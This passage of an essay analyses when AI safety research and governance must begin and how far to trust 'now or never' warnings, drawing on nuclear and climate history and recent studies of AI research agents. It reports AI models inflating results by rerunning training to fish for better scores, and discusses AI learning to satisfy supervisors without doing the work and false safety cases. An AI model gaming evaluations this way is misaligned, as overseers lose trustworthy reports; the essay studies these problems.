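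Autonomous weapons are a test of how widely the blinding-laser precedent applies, since governments are discussing them under the same UN convention. Talks began in 2014. A week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Armies already want autonomous weapons badly, which was never true of blinding lasers.

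The warhead treaties had an advantage that an AI treaty might lack, because missiles, silos and submarines were about as large in 1991 as in 1972. When the two governments were finally ready to allow inspections, the inspectors knew what to look for and where. If the number of chips needed for a given training run keeps falling by a factor of three every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 1,200 in four years. If governments again took 19 years to agree to inspections, the training sites might by then be too small to inspect.

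## Safety research: how late can it start?

Inspectors, auditors and AI developers can only use safety methods that already exist. How early researchers have to start depends less on the total amount of work than on how much of it has to be done in sequence.

### Sequential and parallel work

Parallel work can be divided among people and done at the same time. If a team has to test a model on 1,000 tasks, ten people can finish in about a tenth of the time one person would take. In sequential work, each step needs the result of the one before. For example, researchers have to find a flaw in a training method, then develop a fix, then test it.

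A rough formula for how long a programme takes is:

time = years of sequential work + person-years of parallel work ÷ number of people

Suppose a programme has three years of sequential steps and 20 person-years of parallel work. Five people would need seven years, 20 people would need four, and 100 people would need 3.2. No number of people could finish in under three years. A funder who starts late can therefore shorten the parallel work by hiring more people, but can't do much about the sequential steps.

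AI agents can act as extra staff for work that can be done in parallel, and they may also finish some sequential steps faster than people do. They help less when a step consists of waiting. A study of how two years with an AI tutor affect children takes at least two years, however quickly an AI can analyse the results.

### Ord on when to do what

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which work against existential risk people should do early. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safe may later find that a different danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers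 would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out before it has put years into the mistake. People who learn a skill early have longer to use it. Recruiting early can matter even more, since Ord thought an hour of it might well produce a hundred hours of work later.

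Ord's last reason for starting early is that some work has to be done in sequence, which he calls serial depth. He compares it to a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one floor before starting the next. He was least certain about this reason, because the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most.

Ord therefore advised spending the following decade mostly on recruiting, training and choosing a direction, and leaving most narrowly targeted research for later. He made an exception for early research that helps with those aims, such as a study that shows whether a risk is credible or draws academics into the field.

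That advice assumed there was plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median answer gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Suppose a researcher spends a year recruiting two people, who then need two years of training. If ten years are left, the recruits add 14 years of work in return for the researcher's one, but if only three are left, they finish training too late to contribute. Ord's reasoning therefore favours targeted research more strongly when there is less time. It is also easier to foresee which targeted research will be useful when the danger is close.

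Nobody knows which case we are in. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should take this uncertainty seriously, and that it matters even more for a community's portfolio of work than for one person's plans. Some people can train recruits who will be useful in 2035, while others work on projects that could be ready by 2028.

### A four-year programme

Suppose a safety programme has four steps that take a year each and must happen in order, and the dangerous system has a 15 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. If the team starts now, it has a 52 per cent chance (0.85⁴) of finishing before the system arrives. If it starts in two years, it will finish six years from now, and the chance falls to 38 per cent (0.85⁶).

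Now suppose that AI tools that halve the research time appear within those two years. The team that starts late then needs only two years, so it finishes four years from now and has the same 52 per cent chance as a team that starts now.

The comparison assumes a team starting now never uses the new tools. If it does use them, it will have done half the work when they arrive and can do the other half in one year. It then finishes three years from now, with a 61 per cent chance of being in time.

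| How much faster research gets after two years | Start now | Start in two years | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Twice as fast | 61% | 52% | 9 points |
| Ten times as fast | 70% | 68% | 2 points |

Better tools reduce the loss from delaying safety research, but the loss is close to zero only if the tools are so good that two years of human work is trivial by comparison. A small loss may still be worth accepting, because a funder who waits saves two years of salaries that might have been spent on the wrong problem.

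The tools could also make the dangerous system arrive sooner. If they double the yearly chance of its arrival, from 15 to 30 per cent, the team that starts late has a 35 per cent chance of finishing in time, which is slightly worse than without the tools. Anyone who wants to delay safety research therefore has to argue that AI will help safety research more than it helps the rest of AI development.

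### When a problem can wait for AI

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave to AI. They expect that AI able to do research would produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. A sceptic might say people should then work only on alignment, because an aligned superintelligence could solve everything else.

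MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, extra searching by hand makes a difference only until the AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would like at least a few people to become experts in it. In other cases they think waiting is a mistake:

| Why the problem can't wait | Example |
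|---|---|
| It arises before AI can solve it | A small group uses moderately capable AI to seize power, and so controls the more capable AI that comes later |
| The chance to deal with it disappears first | Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that may last for decades |
| Some steps stay slow whatever AI can do | Officials need time to learn the background, and replacing a bad leader can take years |
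| Early work determines how useful the AI will be | Researchers gather data that AI can learn from, or decide how an AI adviser should behave |

Aligning superintelligence is a special case because it can't be left to an aligned superintelligence, which won't exist until the work is done. People who hope to hand the problem over to AI have a weaker system in mind, one that is good enough at research to solve it but can't yet do terrible damage. Their plan needs the period between those two abilities to be long enough for the work. That period would last two years if AI became a competent alignment researcher in 2028 and dangerous in 2030, but it wouldn't exist at all if AI became dangerous first.

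### How good AI is at research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Two models that had never seen the human paper each got 3,000 hours on AI chips to beat a strong existing method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent if we ignore how much Sol's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

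Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its own notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This can make a worthless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The researchers had to check everything the models reported, which used up some of the time that automation is supposed to save.

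GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its work. Their training data probably included the human paper, so their results couldn't show whether they would have invented its method. But neither model matched that method, which suggests that AI has trouble carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. One question, which came partly from people at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas", or characters, that language models take on. An agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

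The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but their judgement was poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their budgets unused.

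Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures.

The agents in that study mainly used Claude Opus 4.8. The same model did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), where it had to fix known faults such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its best methods could beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, and it did no better when it started from human ideas. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because each person had at most eight hours and could propose only one idea, which they could not refine through experiments.

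The main difference between the tasks was probably whether someone could define success beforehand. The researchers had already chosen tests for the known faults, so the model could keep trying until its score improved. Nobody has such a test for whether a superintelligence will behave well.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI researchers could produce a convincing but false safety case without trying to deceive anyone. Human researchers also make mistakes that nobody notices, but copies of one AI share weights and training, so they are more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 20 per cent.

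People are still valuable in the work that AI does worst. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people and agents design benchmarks together, and found that people matter most for ideas. It also found that current agents aren't good enough at finding where cheating occurs in a piece of research.

All of this could change quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

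So a funder can currently leave much of the engineering and many well-defined repairs to AI, but not choosing what to study or judging whether an answer is good enough. How much this shortens the four-year programme depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI makes the engineering almost instant, the programme would take about two years if engineering was half of the work, and about three if it was a quarter.

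### Irving's case that the answers will come too late

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He says the figure is imprecise and reflects how many basic questions about AI are still open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

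Irving told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, that he doubts evidence from today's models will be enough. Developers can still supervise these models in most respects, and he expects a "phase shift" once AI surpasses the people checking it. He gave the example of a program that learns the board game Go by playing one weak opponent, picks up tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. An AI whose supervisors can't follow its work might likewise learn to satisfy them without doing the work well.

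Irving wants more theory for this reason. Researchers can write a mathematical model of an AI far more capable than its supervisors and try to prove whether a given training method would still work. He says AI companies do hardly any of this work. He also thinks AI could speed up theory more than experiments, because a computer can check a proof, which gives the AI a clear measure of success.

Some mathematicians are starting safety research now. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal this summer, immediately said he would switch to AI safety, and in September announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), Tsimerman accepts that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more good in the short term. But if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, that would save more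 than eight million lives on average. This is a good argument for doing the work at some point, but to show that it should start this year, Tsimerman would also have to explain what would be lost by starting later.

The opposing view is that research on today's models is worth more than early theory. Irving says people at AI companies have repeatedly seen experiments succeed, and he accepts that they may be right. Ord's point about nearsightedness also supports this view. A theorist who began in 2014 had to guess what kind of AI to study, whereas a researcher today can examine systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Amodei similarly said that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

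One of Irving's own examples is a problem that researchers discovered by experiment. Some researchers hope to supervise a very capable AI by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tried this with people debating physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the mistake in it. The problem is easy to describe in theory now that researchers know about it, but nobody has a good solution.

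But Barnes found the problem by studying people. According to Irving, today's models can debate for only a few rounds before their reasoning breaks down, so an experiment using only those models might have missed the problem. Experiments seem most useful when researchers design them around a difficulty they expect to face later, and some theory helps them decide which difficulties to look for.

Good behaviour in current models doesn't settle how late safety research can start either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most of today's models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

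If Irving is right that the main questions will stay open, starting more research today won't settle them in time, which is why he also wants a pause. He told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence would most likely arrive in two to three years. If that means even odds within two and a half years, the chance of it arriving in any given year is about 24 per cent. The four-year programme would then have a 33 per cent chance of finishing in time if it starts now, and 19 per cent if it starts in two years. A pause that stopped all progress for two years would raise the 33 per cent to 57 per cent.

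Irving admits that superintelligence might take 10 or 20 years. Suppose it has an even chance of arriving within 15 years. The programme then has an 83 per cent chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives if it starts now, and a 76 per cent chance if it starts in two years. Both the delay and the pause therefore matter much less than they would on a shorter timeline.

The programme in the example is useless until it is complete, but Irving expects Resolution's work to be useful before it is finished. If researchers showed that a popular way of supervising AI fails once the AI passes a certain level of ability, companies could avoid it immediately, and governments would have a stronger reason to slow AI development.

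### Which research has a real latest start date

If the dangerous system has the same chance of arriving every year, there is no last safe day to start, so "now or never" is the wrong description. If that chance is 15 per cent, the four-year programme's chance of finishing in time falls from 52 per cent to 44 after one year of delay, 38 after two and 32 after three. A funder who requires at least a 25 per cent chance could wait about four and a half years before starting, but that limit depends on how much risk the funder will accept.

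The clearest deadlines are for observing things that are about to disappear. To learn how AI tutors affect children, researchers need a comparison group of children who don't use them, which will be hard to find once nearly all children do. If models are losing the readable reasoning that monitors depend on, researchers have to record how much that reasoning reveals while it is still there. They also can't test an old model after its developer has deleted the last copy. No future AI could go back and collect such evidence, and most of it is cheap to collect now.

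Methods for checking research done by AI also have a real deadline, because companies need them before relying on that research. Sam Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. If good methods take two years to develop, work on them has to start by the end of 2026 for them to be ready by the end of 2028. AI can help develop them, but people would need an independent way to tell whether its help was sound.

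Putting off work that depends on training people or making equipment is also risky. An inspector may need years of experience. AI might speed up the design of chips that report their location, but it wouldn't replace the chips already in data centres.

If Irving is right about proofs, AI may soon do much of the mathematics in safety theory, and a proof that would take a person a year today may not be worth starting. Deciding which theorem would make an AI safer is harder to hand over, because a proof checker can't detect whether a mathematical model leaves out something important. So people who want to use AI for theory later should work on choosing the problems now.

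The case for a deadline is weakest for fixing known faults in current models. AI can already do some of this work well, and developers can run many attempts at once. They still have reason to be prompt, since a sycophantic chatbot gives people bad advice every day it stays in use, but the fault can still be fixed later.

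## How far to trust the person who says it is now or never

The person who tells legislators and funders that a window is closing usually wants them to act. Most of them can't inspect the chips or count the votes themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the speaker.

### What the claim is worth by itself

Suppose a campaigner considers 100 opportunities, 20 of which really are about to disappear. The campaigner says "now or never" for 90 per cent of those 20 and for 60 per cent of the other 80, which makes 18 correct warnings and 48 false ones. A listener who hears one of these 66 warnings should therefore put the chance that it is true at about 27 per cent, up from 20 per cent before the warning.

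The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

chance that the claim is true = b × t ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of such windows that really are closing, t is how often the speaker raises the alarm when a window is closing, and f is how often the speaker raises it when the window isn't. A speaker who sometimes says "this can wait" has a lower f, which changes the result a great deal:

| Speaker | Warns if the window is closing | Warns if it isn't | Chance that a warning is true | Chance that the window is closing if the speaker says it can wait |
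|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always urgent | 100% | 100% | 20% | Never says so |
| Usually urgent | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Selective | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Cautious | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The cautious speaker fails to warn of four in ten real closures, but their warnings are still far stronger evidence than those of someone who usually says things are urgent.

People who say it is now or never are more credible if they have also said that something they want themselves can wait. It is easy to say this about an opponent's project, as trade groups often do about safety rules. Ord said it about his own cause in 2014, when he was worried about existential risk but advised leaving most narrowly targeted safety research for later.

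Additional speakers add evidence only if they reach their conclusions independently. If five speakers who usually sound urgent each reach their own conclusion and all raise the alarm, the chance that they are right rises to about 65 per cent. If all five are repeating the same forecast, the chance stays at 27 per cent. An open letter with a thousand signatures may be closer to the second case. The most alarmed people are also the most likely to write the letter. If ten groups look at a window that isn't closing, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it is, there is a 65 per cent chance that the public will hear at least one false alarm.

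A listener usually learns more by checking the claimed mechanism than by hearing from another speaker. Suppose 80 per cent of true claims pass the check, but only 10 per cent of false ones do. If a claim passes, the probability that it is true rises from 27 per cent to 75 per cent.

Acting now can still be right when the claim is weak. In the starting case of the two-date model, acting now was better once the closing risk was above 17.5 per cent. The listener's estimate was already 20 per cent before the speech raised it to 27, so the speech made no difference to the decision.

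### Who gains from urgency

Campaign groups raise money and get meetings when a deadline is near. The advocate who said Fable 5 had opened a short window runs a think tank that briefs policymakers, and told readers to discount the argument for that reason. An AI company may want a law passed quickly because its rivals would find it harder to comply, or blocked quickly because it would affect the company's own products. Investors in AI companies do well when customers fear being left behind. In an emergency, governments can get budgets and powers that legislators would otherwise refuse.

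Other people gain from delay, and their claims that there is no hurry deserve the same skepticism. The fuel industry was willing to keep studying leaded petrol for decades. Politicians may prefer to wait even when nobody is lobbying them. Levy points out in *Preventive War* that leaders face the political consequences of a war they start today but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors.

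A speaker's interest in a claim raises f, because the speaker would probably have said the same thing even if the window weren't closing. But it doesn't make the claim false. Anthropic would benefit if the United States kept chips away from its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't change the chips' effect on China's progress. The best way to estimate f is to look at how earlier warnings turned out, and some of the best-documented ones have nothing to do with AI.

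### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and the idea of attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own became widespread. The historian Gentile notes that American leaders were often cryptic about the idea because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. Some civilians were blunter, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war while it still had no bomb, and for fighting if the threat failed.

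These people were right that the window would close. *The only completely safe course* (Fay, 2014) recounts that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. That July, the Central Intelligence Agency had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953, so the window closed about four years earlier than the agency expected.

They were wrong that disaster would follow. The Soviet Union neither attacked the United States nor forced it to surrender, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Luck may have played a part. Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war. If the risk of such a war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since 1949. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been only 2 per cent. The record is therefore good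 evidence against the view that war was nearly certain, but weak evidence that the danger was small.

The proposed remedy was also terrible. An attack would certainly have started a war to avoid one that might never happen, and Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". The attack might not even have worked, since a committee of American officers reported in May 1949 that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union give up.

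### The "window of vulnerability"

By the late 1970s it was the Americans who feared attack. The Soviet Union was putting several warheads on each big missile, and many American strategists believed it would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles in their silos. They expected this "window of vulnerability" to last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived later in the decade. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, Henry Kissinger's view implied five to seven dangerous years.

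This claim had a mechanism and a date, but the date was wrong. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares American estimates with Soviet records. American intelligence believed that half the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In Soviet tests, that distance was about 350 to 400 metres.

That difference matters a lot when the target is a hardened silo. The chance that one warhead destroys it is roughly

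1 − 0.5^((R ÷ C)²)

where R is how close the warhead has to land and C is the distance within which half of them do. Suppose R is 250 metres. If C is also 250, one warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo and two have a 75 per cent chance. If C is 375, two warheads have only a 46 per cent chance. (The value of R is invented, but the two values of C are the midpoints of the American and Soviet figures.) Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the ability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

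President Reagan had campaigned on the danger that a Soviet attack could destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos. In January 1983 he asked a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, to decide where to put a new missile called the MX. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) still believed that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the silos, but said it was a mistake to consider the silos in isolation. If Soviet warheads hit the silos and the bomber bases at the same time, most of the bombers on alert would already have taken off. If they hit the bomber bases first, early enough to catch the bombers on the ground, the United States would have more than 15 minutes to launch its land-based missiles. The submarines at sea would survive either way.

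The New Yorker's *Notes and Comment* (1983) overstated slightly when it said that the commission had in effect found that the window didn't exist, since the commission still thought the imbalance in missiles was dangerous. But the commission's refusal to treat the silos as an emergency is fairly credible, because it wanted the MX and the window was one of the best arguments for building it. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Reagan endorsed the commission's plan to put 100 MX missiles in existing silos, the kind that were supposed to be defenceless.

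The claim was also weak on what the United States stood to lose. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that deterrence needs a force that can survive an attack and retaliate, and that superiority beyond that adds nothing. The United States had such a force throughout.

#### Do states take their chances?

The fear of a window of vulnerability assumes that an enemy with a temporary advantage will use it. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) that states seldom go to war just because the balance temporarily favours them. Germany, for instance, had an excellent chance to attack Russia in 1905, when Russia was losing a war with Japan and facing a revolution at home. Germany went to war in 1914 instead, when Russia was stronger and German generals feared it would soon be stronger still.

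Levy points out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that Lebow mainly compared cases in which a state had an advantage, and paid less attention to the fear of losing one. That fear can be much more dangerous, as in Germany in 1914 or Japan in 1941. Lebow's finding is therefore reassuring about a rival who is briefly ahead, but not about a government whose advisers keep telling it that it is about to lose its lead.

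*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* finds that 29 per cent of wars over almost two centuries were pre-emptive or preventive. This doesn't contradict Lebow, because the figure is a share of wars and he was asking what share of windows states acted on. If there had been 1,000 windows and 100 wars, 29 of those wars would have been pre-emptive or preventive, so states would have acted on fewer than 3 per cent of their windows.

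### Climate deadlines

In 2018 campaigners and newspapers began to say that the world had 12 years to prevent a climate catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the number to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The report estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. The slogan kept only the earliest year and implied that catastrophe would begin then, although the risks rise gradually as the world warms.

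Asayama and colleagues expect most of the harm from climate change to be slow or intermittent. If a deadline passes without a catastrophe, people may stop believing climate scientists. They also warn that governments facing a tight deadline may be tempted to move it, for example by letting temperatures exceed the limit and promising to bring them down later. In the worst case, leaders could use the language of emergency to justify authoritarian rule.

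Some earlier deadlines have already passed. In 2017, seven prominent climate figures wrote that the world had three years to get on track. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) checked their specific targets and found that none was on track. They wanted electric cars to make up 15 per cent of new sales by 2020, but the figure for 2019 was 2.6 per cent. They also wanted annual sales of green bonds to pass $810 billion, but sales in 2019 were perhaps $255 billion. Their main goal was for emissions to start falling by 2020. Emissions did fall that year, but only because of the coronavirus, so checking that goal alone would have suggested success.

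The critics don't measure how much these deadlines reduce trust, and Asayama and colleagues accept that the 12-year slogan may have helped create a sense of urgency. The forecast behind it has also proved more accurate than the slogan. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, although scientists use a longer average to decide when the world has crossed that line.

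Some climate windows may really close. *Tipping points too risky to bet against* (Lenton, 2019) reports estimates that the Amazon could pass a tipping point once people have cleared between 20 and 40 per cent of it, and that about 17 per cent had been lost since 1970. This claim includes a mechanism and a quantity that anyone can track by satellite. *Deadline for climate action* (European Geosciences Union) describes another careful claim, a calculation of the last year in which governments could begin drastic emissions cuts and still meet a given temperature target, which is 2035 for 2°C. Readers who disagree can change the target or the assumptions and see how far the date moves.

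### How dated AI claims have turned out

Few claims about AI come with a date. These six do, or at least ask for something by a particular time:

| Who and when | What was to close | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | America's lead over China in AI | About 2031 | Not yet due; American models still lead |
| Open letter, March 2023 | The chance to agree on safety rules before anyone trained a model stronger than GPT-4 | At once, with a pause of at least six months | No pause; many stronger models; no catastrophe so far |
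| Dario Amodei to the US Senate, July 2023 | Time to prepare before AI could help many more people to carry out biological attacks | July 2025 to July 2026 | No known attack of this kind; mixed evidence about the ability |
| Heads of more than 40 European companies, July 2025 | The chance to postpone duties under the EU's AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models, August 2026 for high-risk systems | The first set began on time; lawmakers postponed the second in May 2026 |
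| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | The chance to agree on binding limits | End of 2026 | No agreement; a new deadline of late 2027 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Time to prevent a group of AI agents from taking over computers across the internet | March to September 2027 | Not yet due |

We can't estimate from six well-known claims what share of all such claims are true. The European companies had the firmest dates because those dates were set by law.

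The 2023 letter resembles the calls for war before 1949. Its window closed, but the disaster it warned of hasn't followed, at least in the first three and a half years. In March 2023 a handful of companies could have agreed not to go beyond GPT-4, and today anyone can download a stronger model. The chance to pause also came back in a different form, since OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026. The part of the letter's claim that has held up worst is that a later pause wouldn't be enough, which it never explained.

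### The bioweapon warnings

Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate was one of many about AI and biological weapons. Leicht wrote in 2024 that safety advocates had used this danger because it made AI risk easy to picture, and that some officials came away more alarmed than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that current models gave little help with such weapons, the advocates lost credibility.

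The best test so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of biology tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the core tasks.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that those models made beginners dangerous. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial this size would have missed the difference about three times in four. The trial also didn't test what AI can do for people with training.

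Developers have since released much stronger models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds, for help with known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for help with new kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

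Amodei had given a range of two to three years. Mid-2025 models came at the start of that range, and the trial found no clear effect on beginners. Opus 5.5 came about two months after the range ended, and Anthropic thought the danger serious enough to plan for. That makes the forecast look roughly right or slightly early, although Anthropic's precaution doesn't measure the danger, and Anthropic is Amodei's own company. The forecast gave officials in 2023 a usable estimate of how long they had to prepare, unlike the false claim that the danger had already arrived.

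### Why the record is hard to read

Successful prevention can look like a false alarm. Gavin gives the example of American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which were very expensive and may have prevented a catastrophe, though that is hard to prove or disprove.

The opposite mistake is to trust a warning only once the disaster is visible, which can take decades. Yandell Henderson warned about leaded petrol in 1925. Anyone who judged his warning in 1935 would probably have called it a false alarm, since sales were booming and few people could see any harm.

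Together these biases can distort a record badly. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are true, and people act in time on ten of those, so nobody sees any harm from them. If damage is visible in only four of the other ten cases after five years, an observer will conclude that 4 per cent of the claims were true, although 16 of the 96 apparent false alarms were also true.

Believers can abuse this argument by treating every quiet year as proof that their warnings worked. Comparing places that acted with places that didn't sometimes helps. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might misread the date. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries benefited from software that others had already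 repaired. For AI, the comparison is often impossible because a dangerous model could affect every country at once, so observers have to check the mechanism instead.

### False alarms and silence

Suppose officials have a 30 per cent chance of acting on an advocate's warning, and acting on a true one has a benefit of 100. After a false alarm, the chance that they act on the next warning falls to 20 per cent. The advocate expects that next warning to have an 80 per cent chance of being true, so a false alarm today reduces its expected benefit from 24 to 16. If today's warning has a probability p of being true, giving it has an expected benefit of 30p now and an expected loss of 8(1 − p) later. The advocate should give the warning if p is above about 21 per cent.

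The threshold for raising the alarm depends heavily on what is at stake. If today's danger is ten times as bad as the next one, the threshold falls below 3 per cent. People who believe that AI could kill everyone therefore have a good reason to raise the alarm on thin evidence, and those who think there will be no second chance have no reason to save their credibility for later. Listeners should expect most of these warnings to be wrong, even if the people giving them are honest.

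Stating the odds can reduce the damage. "There is a one-in-five chance that this will be impossible by 2028" is less exciting than "now or never", so officials might act on it only 25 per cent of the time. But if nothing happens, the speaker hasn't been proved wrong. If the loss of influence is 3 percentage points instead of 10, the warning is worth giving whenever p is above about 9 per cent. But as Leicht observed, careful wording tends to disappear in short meetings and press reports, and people remember the frightening scenario.

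Someone who raises a false alarm is embarrassed, but if they wrongly stay silent, the harm falls on other people, who may never learn they could have been warned. Researchers with a reputation to protect may therefore speak too rarely, even as campaigners speak too often.

Asayama and colleagues also criticise climate scientists' silence about the 12-year deadline. Most regarded it as a misreading of their work, but few said so in public, and their silence looked like agreement. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly, even at the risk of angering activists. An AI safety researcher who publicly rejects an ally's false deadline takes the same risk, but gains a lower rate of false alarms, f. If f falls from 60 to 10 per cent, the researcher's next warning has a 69 per cent chance of being true instead of 27 per cent.
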